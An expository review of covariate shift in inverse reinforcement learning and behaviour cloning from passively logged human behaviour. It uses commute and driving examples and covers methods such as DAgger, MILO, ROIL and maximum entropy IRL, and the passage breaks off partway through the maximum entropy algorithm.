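# Covariate shift in inverse reinforcement learning from passively observed human behaviour

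## Demonstrations, passive logs and covariate shift

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers what a person wants from a record of what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss it alongside a branch of economics that fits much the same model to people's decisions over time. Most of the theory assumes that an expert is showing a learner how to do a known task, but most existing records come from people who were driving, shopping or treating patients with no learner in mind. Those who infer a person's wants from such a record usually intend to apply them elsewhere, in situations the person avoided, after a price or a road has changed, or among options the person never had. Covariate shift is the statistical term for one kind of mismatch between the record and its use, though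 people often use it loosely for the other kinds too.

### A commute as a decision process

A woman who drives to work each morning can cross the river by a toll bridge or go round by a free road. IRL describes her morning as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations she can be in (her place on the map, the time, the traffic), and each state has a set of actions open to her. Its transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Its reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action $a$ in each state $s$, here subtracting points for minutes, tolls and lateness. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards and penalties. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parking fine of 10 points three steps ahead counts as 7.29 points now. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that affects what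 happens next.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and running a policy produces a rollout, a sequence of situations and actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a rollout as a product. If the woman takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and the bridge jams with probability 0.2, the rollout "home, bridge, jam" has probability 0.14. The 0.2 is a fact about traffic. The 0.7 is a fact about her, and IRL tries to explain it by supposing that she aims for a high expected total of discounted reward,

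$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a set of observed rollouts, given a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The classical version also assumes that the learner knows all the states and the exact transition probabilities, that the record of the person's behaviour has no gaps, and that the person acts optimally.

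Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation, without inferring a reward function. This may be enough for mornings like those in the record. A reward function is more useful when conditions change. If the bridge closes, a policy that has learned to head for the bridge is useless, but a route planner can still use a reward function that weighs minutes against money, together with the new map.

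Economists have the same purpose. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone cannot show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other rates to predict counterfactual choices, meaning what people would have done in other circumstances.

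### Reading values from frequencies

Nobody takes the best option every time, so most IRL methods assume softmax choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\mu\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\mu\}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and $\mu$ sets how noisy the choices are. If the bridge has a value of −3, the free road has a value of −4, and $\mu$ is 1, the probability of choosing the bridge is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. IRL reverses this calculation. If a driver crosses the bridge on 73 mornings out of 100 and $\mu$ is still 1, the inferred value gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. The log only determines the gap divided by $\mu$, so a gap of 2 with twice the noise would fit equally well. This is one small case of the wider problem that different rewards can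 fit the same behaviour.

The formula also implies that the more firmly someone avoids an option, the less we can learn from a log about how bad she finds it. A gap of five points gives the bridge a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of seven gives it 99.9%. A hundred mornings without a trip on the free road are quite compatible with either gap.

Researchers also interpret the randomness differently. Economists, in Rawat and Rust's account, assume that the person chooses deliberately but knows things that the analyst has not recorded. Gleave and Toyer treat departures from the best action as random mistakes. The formula is the same, but Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model routes and daily schedules, warn that the two interpretations imply different counterfactuals. A reminder on the woman's phone would have prevented her 27 mornings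 on the free road if they were slips, but not if they were the mornings when the radio reported a jam.

### What a passive log lacks

A demonstration is behaviour that someone produces to show a learner how a known task is done. A passive log is a record of behaviour that was not meant to teach anyone. IRL researchers often call both "demonstrations". Gleave and Toyer, for example, use the word for the driving of car makers' customers, and note that such data are attractive because they are cheap to collect at scale.

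Whoever arranges a demonstration knows the task and generally knows which actions are available, while an analyst with a log has to guess both. A stop at a grocer's, for example, may have been the purpose of the trip or an afterthought. Road networks also contain enormous numbers of feasible routes, and, as Tran and colleagues note, the analyst does not observe which of them a traveller considered. Assuming the wrong choice set distorts the inferred reward.

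An experimenter can also choose informative situations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner that picks the transition dynamics under which the expert acts next. It reached an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. In a log, the situations depend on the person's own earlier choices. A driver who always takes the bridge, for example, never meets the junctions on the free road. Which situations are logged also depends on the recording equipment. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, simulate this with a small maze in which cameras record some rooms more often than others, so the share of data from each room does not match the share of time the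 expert spends there.

Passive logs of everyday life also have many confounders, which are unrecorded influences on both an action and its consequences. Tran and colleagues describe a parent who drops a child at school, goes to work, perhaps shops, and drives home, and who one day bypasses a tolled road. The detour could reflect sensitivity to the price. It could equally reflect the school's deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS trace or congestion that other drivers caused. A sufficiently flexible reward function will incorporate the effects of all six, although only the first is an attitude to tolls.

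Finally, the person may still have been learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people learning to navigate a small grid. The observer considered 25 candidate reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 rollouts, an observer who wrongly assumed a fixed policy gave it a probability barely above 4%. The earliest rollouts were the most misleading, which supports the laboratory habit of letting demonstrators practise before recording starts, but passive logs have no such practice period.

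Giles and Chan also found that a person's learning can help an observer who models it correctly. In their simplest example, two buttons each yield an apple or a banana entirely at random. If the person has settled habits, her presses reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. But if she is still learning, she presses the same button again after getting the fruit she likes and switches after getting the other, which reveals her preference.

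### People who teach and people who merely act

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives the example of a cook making chicken for dinner, who works efficiently and keeps the raw meat away from other food. If a novice is watching, she may make a point of washing her hands where the novice can see. In the paper's model, a person who is just doing a task favours rollouts with high reward, while a person who is showing it to someone favours rollouts that would lead an observer to infer the true reward.

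In the experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them points. Participants who played only for their own score took efficient routes. Participants who knew that someone else would learn from their path wandered over several safe colours and doubled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those playing only for score. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the paths of participants who knew someone would learn from them.

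Teaching can be worthwhile even when the teacher gives up some reward to do it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game in which a human knows the reward function, a robot does not, and both receive the human's reward. In its example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

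Suppose a paperclip is worth $\theta = 0.49$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta = 0.51$. If she thinks only of her own turn, as the person in a passive log does, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour can conclude only that $\theta$ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, she gets $92(1-\theta)$ from staples alone, $92\theta$ from paperclips alone and 51 from starting with one of each, so the mixed pair is best whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

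A learner that expects to be taught infers more from each action. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that expectation is wrong. They call a person who simply pursues the goal literal and a person who acts to inform the learner pedagogic. Suppose a robot must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, with even odds at the start, and sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal walker uses grass or pavement equally often, so a robot that assumes a literal walker ends up two-thirds confident that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic walker would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes a pedagogic walker becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even if the walker was literal.

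Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the milder one. Write $U(\text{human},\text{learner})$ for the payoff the two share, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$U(P,P)\ \ge\ U(P,L)\ \ge\ U(L,L)\ \ge\ U(L,P).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each learner is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal human does. A learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour misses some information, but the lowest-ranked pairing is the one in which the learner mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

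Milli and Dragan then ran both learners on the tile data of Ho and colleagues. Even with people who had been asked to teach, the literal learner did at least as well as the other, though the difference was not significant. About 30% of those people fitted the literal model better, which explains only part of the result. They also show that a model can predict behaviour more accurately and yet infer the reward less accurately. The literal model is the sensible default for a passive log, where nobody was teaching.

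### Four changes between log and use

Covariate shift has an exact definition. Let $X$ be the input to a prediction and $Y$ the response. Seo and colleagues state it as

$$p_{\text{train}}(Y\mid X=x)=p_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X=x)\ \text{ for all } x,\qquad p_{\text{train}}(X)\neq p_{\text{test}}(X).$$

For behaviour, $X$ is the recorded situation and $Y$ is the person's action. Covariate shift assumes that the person would act in every situation as before and that only the frequency of the situations differs. Whether this assumption holds depends on what has changed.

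Suppose a cloned policy drives the woman's car and drifts towards the kerb. The car is now in a position she never let it reach, but what she would do there has not changed. This is covariate shift in the strict sense. It is unusual in that the learner's own errors produce the new situations, so errors can grow over a rollout.

Suppose instead that roadworks narrow the bridge to one lane. At the same junction and the same hour, she now turns the other way because the bridge leads into a queue. The transition dynamics have changed and so has her action, so the first half of the definition no longer holds. Her dislike of queues and tolls has not changed, so a learned reward function may still apply where a cloned policy does not. But the reward function may fail too. Villin and colleagues show that behaviour under one set of dynamics leaves some components of the reward undetermined, however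 many rollouts the learner collects. They cite earlier proofs that behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to determine them.

A new ferry gives her an option that the log does not contain, so the old probabilities cannot all stay the same. This too is outside the definition of covariate shift. The analyst can still use softmax to forecast her choices if the ferry's value can be computed from its price and speed. If that value is −3, the forecast is 42% each for the bridge and the ferry and 16% for the free road. The formula keeps the odds of bridge against free road at 73 to 27 however closely the ferry resembles either of them. The analyst cannot test this restriction with a log from before the ferry.

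The least visible change is in causes that nobody recorded. Say she takes the bridge on 95% of school mornings and 40% of others, and the log does not record which are which. If four mornings in five are school mornings, she takes the bridge on 84% of logged mornings. In the summer holidays she takes it on only 40%, so the assumption fails, but nothing in $X$ has changed. If the log had a column for school days, the same summer would be plain covariate shift, with a larger share of the non-school mornings already in the log. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also uses "covariate shift" for the effect of unobserved confounders. On the strict definition that is a mistake, and it matters because the standard correction for covariate shift does not work when confounders are unobserved.

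### Importance weighting and coverage

That correction is importance weighting, which gives each record the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{log}}(x)$. The weighted average error over the log is then an unbiased estimate of the error in use, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) sets out. Suppose 10 of the 200 mornings in a log were foggy and the policy will run in a place where half of all mornings are foggy. Each foggy morning then gets a weight of 10 and each clear one about 0.53. The estimate depends heavily on the 10 foggy mornings, and by the usual formula the 200 records have an effective sample size of about 38.

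The full weight is a ratio for situation and action together. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) shows that it reduces to a ratio for situations alone only if the response to each situation is unchanged. The analyst then needs to know which situations will come up, but not what the person would do in them. This condition does not hold in the summer holidays, so reweighting the recorded situations cannot turn 84% into 40%.

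Analysts use the same arithmetic to evaluate a new policy from an old log. Here $X$ is the situation and the action together, and $Y$ is what followed. If the logged policy took an action 2% of the time and the new policy always takes it, each record of that action gets a weight of 50 and every other record gets a weight of zero, so only about twenty records in a thousand affect the estimate. Over three such steps in a row, the weights multiply to 125,000.

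*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes shrinking large weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns 50 into about 7, but introduces some bias. Tran and colleagues review methods that avoid the long product by directly estimating how often each pair of situation and action would occur under the new policy relative to the log. When the situations aren't known in advance, Seo and colleagues train against the worst mix of situations that some policy could produce, while keeping that mix close to the one in the log.

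All of this requires coverage, meaning that the log must include the situations and actions that matter in deployment. If the logged policy never took an action, the log contains no record of it to reweight. Spencer and colleagues express the requirement as a finite bound on how much more often the learner visits any state than the expert did. Roboticists who lack coverage can collect more data in the states the robot reaches, the usual remedy in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Researchers working from a finished log of other people's behaviour can seldom ask anyone for more data.

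A reward function can score a road that no one in the log drove, using the road's length and toll. But as Gleave and Toyer point out, reward functions that explain the log equally well can assign different values to unvisited places. The score is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that length and toll are what would matter to the driver there.

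## Driving copied from recordings

ALVINN, one of the earliest driving systems to learn by imitation, was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the network on simulated pictures of roads. The simulation was slow and did not always resemble real driving. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that was trained on gentle bends and had trouble with a sharp one. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version, which learned to predict the steering direction from the camera image while a person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. The network could then steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road it had not seen.

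The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recording contained no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back. A network driving on its own will sometimes stray a little. When it does, it receives an image unlike any in its training data, is more likely to steer badly, and may stray further. A longer recording of good driving would not have helped much, because good drivers rarely stray that far.

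Pomerleau used software to generate the missing views. From each camera image, it computed 14 others, showing the road as it would have looked from up to 1.25 metres to either side and at angles of up to 6 degrees. Pomerleau then calculated the steering direction for each new image that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. The recoveries in the training data therefore came from a rule about what drivers want, rather than from anything the driver had done. That rule is safe enough for keeping to a lane, but it would be much harder to write one for a doctor or a shopper.

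Networks trained with the extra images still had weaknesses. One was trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. The edges of the road were indistinct, so it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was on its left when it drove the other way.

Later systems that took the driver's previous action as an input had a related problem. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a fraction of a second later, so a clone can predict the recordings very well by repeating the previous action. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes by mistake at a yellow light and then keeps braking, because its own mistake is now the input that predicts braking. They list reports of this behaviour from several research groups between 2006 and 2019. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal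 the fault, because the previous action in those recordings is always the human driver's.

### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a trip has $T$ steps and, at each step, a clone has probability $e$ of choosing a different action from the driver's in the situations she meets. The chance of at least one mistake is at most $Te$, and one mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $T^2e$. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic bound for behaviour cloning.

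A closer count comes from asking when the first mistake happens, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, do. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If the car never gets back on course, it loses that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;=\;T-\frac{(1-e)\big(1-(1-e)^{T}\big)}{e}.$$

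With $e=0.01$ and $T=100$, this comes to $100-99\times0.634$, or about 37 steps off course. If someone put the car back on course immediately after each mistake, the expected loss would be $Te$, or 1 step. The clone agrees with the driver 99% of the time in both cases. When mistakes are rare, the formula is close to $eT^2/2$, so doubling the length of the trip roughly quadruples the loss. At $e=0.001$, the loss is 4.9 steps over a trip of 100 and 18.8 over a trip of 200.

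Most real mistakes fall between these extremes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the learner's extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert needs five steps to get back into lane, $u$ is about 5. If the wrong action sends the car off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

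In this second bound, however, $e$ is the error rate in the situations the learner meets. A recording of the driver can only be used to measure a clone's error rate in the situations she meets, and the clone may do far worse in others.

### Asking the driver again

Ross and colleagues designed a procedure called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to bring down the error rate in the learner's own situations. In its simplest form it has five steps:

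1. Record an expert, and train a policy to predict the expert's actions.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a number of rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner's actions only determine the situations in which the expert has to say what to do. The expert may also drive some of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never meet. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uTe$ plus a constant. Here $e$ is the average error, over all the situations collected, of the best single policy the learner could have chosen.

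Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. Cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because its training data contained no examples of the expert jumping from there. DAgger put the learner in that position during training, so it learned to get free.

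The gap between the methods was smaller on a handwriting task, where the learner read words one letter at a time and could use its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Unlike a steering error, which changes the whole view, a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input.

DAgger cannot be used with only a passive log, because step 3 requires questioning the person who was driving. Even a willing driver would find this awkward because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, she would have to supply quick, precise controls for a car that does not respond to them. She would also be saying what she would do, which may not match what she does in traffic. Step 2 also requires running a half-trained policy on the road.

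### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and engineers have often found that cloning works well. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's record covers the situations the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data $e$ goes to zero and no error compounds. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the policy, so some error always remains, and it leads to some situations that the expert never visits. The loss can then grow with $T^2$ unless the expert is there to help. The Goldilocks regime is between these two. Some error still always remains, but the learner visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does.

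In this middle regime the extra cost of cloning is at most $TCue$ (or $T^2e$, if that is smaller). Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor $C$ with a method called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no further contact with the expert. It runs the current policy in the simulator to see which situations the policy reaches, uses importance weighting to make the expert's record match them, and trains again. Suppose $T=100$, $e=0.01$, $C=10$ and each mistake loses one step. Cloning may then lose up to 10 steps, while ALICE loses at most 1 if it estimates the weights exactly and keeps its weighted error at 1%. The weights help only because the policy cannot get everything right. They make it more accurate where it will actually drive and somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

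Spencer and colleagues tested which regime the usual benchmarks belong to by cloning experts on seven standard simulated control tasks, using 25 recorded rollouts for each. The clone matched the expert's score of 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole. It scored 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 with a hopping robot, and 4,605 to the expert's 4,487 with a running one. Nearly all the results were within the expert's margin of variation, so these benchmarks are in the easy regime. Success on them is weak evidence that a method can deal with compounding error, and ALICE had almost no room to show an advantage.

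The experts in these tests were computer programs trained by reinforcement learning, which act on exactly the information the learner receives. People also react to things that no sensor recorded, and this alone can take a problem out of the easy regime. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real applications are in the middle regime. An analyst with a passive log can partly check this by running the learned policy in a simulator and measuring how often it reaches situations missing from the log.

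### How fast does the loss grow?

Researchers disagree about how much the trip length $T$ matters, in large part because they make different assumptions about the learner, the expert and the actions. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a problem with $|S|$ states and $N$ recorded rollouts, in which the expert's action in one state or at one step gives no hint about its action in any other. They prove that, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state at the same step, cloning loses at most about $|S|T^2/N$. They also prove that every learner loses that much on some problem, even if it can question the expert during $N$ trips of its own, as in DAgger.

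In these worst cases, the learner reaches a state that is missing from its data, so it has no information about what the expert would do there or where any action leads. The result is compatible with the guarantee for DAgger, which is also quadratic when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the trip. But it means that access to the expert helps only if mistakes can be repaired.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a much more favourable result by counting whole rollouts instead of single steps. Suppose the learner chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches the expert at every step of 1,700 recorded rollouts. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of new rollouts would contain any disagreement, regardless of their length. If the total reward of a rollout lies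 between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most about 1% of $R$.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for cloning with log loss, which penalises a policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. The penalties over a rollout add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole series of actions, so the method scores each rollout as a whole. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss for a given number of recorded rollouts stayed level or fell as the rollouts got longer.

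This does not alter the earlier arithmetic. A clone that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers still loses 37 steps in 100. The result concerns how many recordings it takes to make such a clone rare, and it depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, as in the easy regime.
- The same parameters must govern every step, so that what the learner finds out at step 3 also helps at step 70. Without this, the bound grows with $T$ even when the total reward is fixed.
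- The total reward must not grow with the length of the trip. If every step carries its own reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. For an expert whose choices are partly random, the loss can again grow with $T^2$ when every step carries its own reward, unless mistakes are reparable in a suitable sense.

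The last condition matters for records of human behaviour, since softmax choice assumes this kind of randomness. The second condition explains most of the difference from Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learner has to work out each step separately.

Both results also assume that the learner can choose exactly the same action as the expert. This makes sense for turning left or right at a junction, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learned angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the trip. If each deviation is 1.1 times the last, an error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

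The result is surprising because it holds even for stable systems, in which disturbances die away on their own. The expert in the proof is deterministic, and its action is a smooth function of the state. The data fit two possible systems, each with its own expert, and each expert's reactions would make the other system unstable. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would fail to match the recorded actions. Any smooth policy that does match them reacts in a way that makes at least one of the systems unstable. The argument applies whatever algorithm produced the policy, so it covers IRL as well as cloning when the learner has only the expert's record and does not know the transition dynamics.

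In a simulation of such a system, applying no control or acting at random led to larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tried. The best learned policies committed to several actions at a time.

Roboticists call this practice action chunking, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why it works in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The policy observes the situation, predicts a series of actions and carries them all out before observing again. If the system is stable by itself and the series is long enough, small errors die away in the meantime, and the policy has fewer chances to overreact to them. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking keeps errors from growing exponentially in such systems. Chunking changes only the learner, so it can be used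 with an old log.

A car with its steering wheel held still does not return to its lane, so this guarantee does not cover chunked steering angles. It better suits policies that output target positions for a lower-level controller to reach, as in many robot arms. For systems that are unstable on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error using only the expert's ordinary record, so different data are needed. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to add random noise to the expert's actions during some recordings and record how the expert corrects for it, without questioning the expert afterwards. In their test with a simulated running robot, this did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds.

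Potholes, gusts of wind and lapses of attention may have disturbed the driving in a passive log much as deliberately added noise would. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids severe compounding errors if the expert's rollouts are sufficiently spread out and the expert's own reactions keep the system stable. On that reasoning, a record of ordinary, slightly careless drivers could be safer to copy than a record of very precise ones. The analyst has to measure how much spread a given log contains.

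### Filling the gaps without the driver

A company that wants to copy its few best drivers may also have years of recordings from its other drivers. Those drivers have drifted, braked late and corrected themselves, so their recordings show how a vehicle behaves in situations that the best drivers avoid. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara et al., 2021) introduces MILO, a method designed to learn from a small amount of expert data and a large amount of data from less skilled behaviour.

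MILO first trains several models of the transition dynamics on the large record. Their predictions of what each action leads to tend to differ more where the record has less data, and MILO uses the size of this difference as a penalty. It then searches for a policy whose simulated rollouts resemble the expert's, while the penalty keeps the policy away from places where the simulation is unreliable.

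The coverage condition is milder than the one in the Goldilocks regime. The large record must contain the situations and actions the expert produces, but it need not contain everything a learner might do. If hard braking makes up 1% of the expert's record and 0.1% of the large one, the ratio is 10, and the method requires this ratio to be finite. The error due to the models then shrinks as the large record grows. The remaining error depends on the size of the expert record and grows in proportion to $T$.

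Chang and colleagues tried MILO on five simulated robots. The large records had a million samples each, from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's score. MILO came close to the expert on three robots and did better than cloning on all five. They deliberately made the task hard for cloning by drawing a few isolated moments from the expert's rollouts. They note that cloning can learn these tasks from a single complete rollout.

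The results also depended heavily on coverage. When Chang and colleagues replaced the large record with one from a policy about half as good, the running robot's score fell from 96% of the expert's to 1%. A four-legged robot's score stayed at 99%, but dropped to 21% when the record came from random actions.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use the same kind of mixed data without a model of the dynamics. They train a classifier to tell expert records from the others, and they weight each record by the classifier's odds that it came from the expert. A record rated 75% likely to be the expert's gets a weight of 3. This lets the policy learn from good moments in mediocre driving. If the method detects unfamiliar conditions during use, it treats the robot's recent behaviour as more mediocre data and retrains on it. In tests on simulated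 robots in noisy conditions, it beat the comparison methods.

MILO and most IRL methods assume that the expert's record shows how often the expert is in each situation. A log may misrepresent these frequencies, for example because some roads have more cameras than others. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with two states in which the log holds the expert's correct action for both, yet two well-known IRL methods settle on a policy that sometimes takes an action the expert never took. Because the log has one record from each state, the methods look for a policy that splits its time evenly between the states, which the expert did not do.

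ROIL (robust offline imitation learning) does not use how often each state appears in the recordings. It considers every policy that agrees with the recorded actions and every reward function in a given set. Any of these policies could be the expert's, and any of the reward functions could be the true one, so ROIL chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the expert. The method requires the transition dynamics, and its basic form assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Under that assumption, only one policy agrees with a log that covers every state, so ROIL recovers the expert's policy exactly.

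One missing state can make ROIL perform much worse than the expert. Doko and colleagues describe an expert who starts at a fork, where one branch leads to a place that earns 1 point per step forever and the other to a place that loses 1 point per step forever. The log contains only records from the good place. With no data from the fork, ROIL takes each branch half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert collects 9 points and ROIL averages 0. A method that used how often each state appears in the log would have chosen the right branch, because every record comes from the good place.

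In tests on a grid of 40 by 40 squares, one of the standard methods did very well when the records came from the expert's own rollouts. When the squares came from a random walk and the expert only supplied the actions, the standard methods did not reliably improve with more data, while ROIL worked in both conditions. ROIL was overcautious with little data, but improved considerably when Doko and colleagues excluded reward functions under which the expert would look incompetent. The random-walk test differs from a passive log because the expert had to supply actions for squares it had not chosen to visit. ROIL is most useful when people chose their own situations and the equipment recorded some of those situations more often than others.

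### Matching whole rollouts

Cloning compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones one situation at a time, and only in situations from the log. Many IRL methods run a candidate policy and compare its rollouts with the recorded ones. If the policy drifts towards the kerb, its rollouts will contain many positions near the kerb, while the log has hardly any. Training penalises this mismatch and so favours actions that lead back to the middle of the lane, even though the log contains no such recovery.

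To do this, the learner has to know where its actions lead. It can learn this from a map, a simulator, a model like MILO's or trial and error on the road. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how much this knowledge helps when the expert's actions are not random. Their method copies the expert in recorded states, and elsewhere picks actions so that it visits each state as often as the expert does. This improves the bound on the loss by a factor of at least $\sqrt{T}$ for a trip of $T$ steps, or tenfold for 100 steps. Without knowledge of the dynamics, IRL is still subject to the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found.

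Matching rollouts also requires a log in which each behaviour appears as often as it does in the person's own driving, an assumption ROIL drops. A policy that reproduces someone's rollouts on today's roads may still not capture why they drive that way. MILO and ROIL both return a policy, not a reward function that could be used to plan a new route when a bridge closes. Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward function that accounts for the rollouts, and it suits road networks well because the map already shows where each turn leads.

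## Route preferences learned from Google Maps trips

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum entropy IRL to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks of ordinary work, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. Each of roughly 300,000 road segments is a state, and each turn at an intersection is an action. The destination is a state where the driver stays without further penalty. It varies by trip, but the reward weights are the same for all trips.

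### Fitting weights to taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 features, which count the miles driven on each kind of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The reward of a route $\zeta$ is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. The method fits the weights so that a simulated driver matches the real drivers' average on each feature, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns.

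Many distributions over routes have the right averages. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. It is a softmax over whole routes,

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$ over all the routes considered. The weights that match the averages are also the ones that make the recorded routes most probable, and the algorithm finds them in four steps:

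1. Guess the weights and compute the reward of every road segment.
2. Work backwards from the destination, which has a value of 0. The value of any other place is $V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\{r(s,a)+V(s')\}$, where $s'$ is the place that action $a$ leads to. Each turn then has probability $\exp\{r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)\}$.
3. Run forwards from the origin with these probabilities to get the expected number of visits to each segment.
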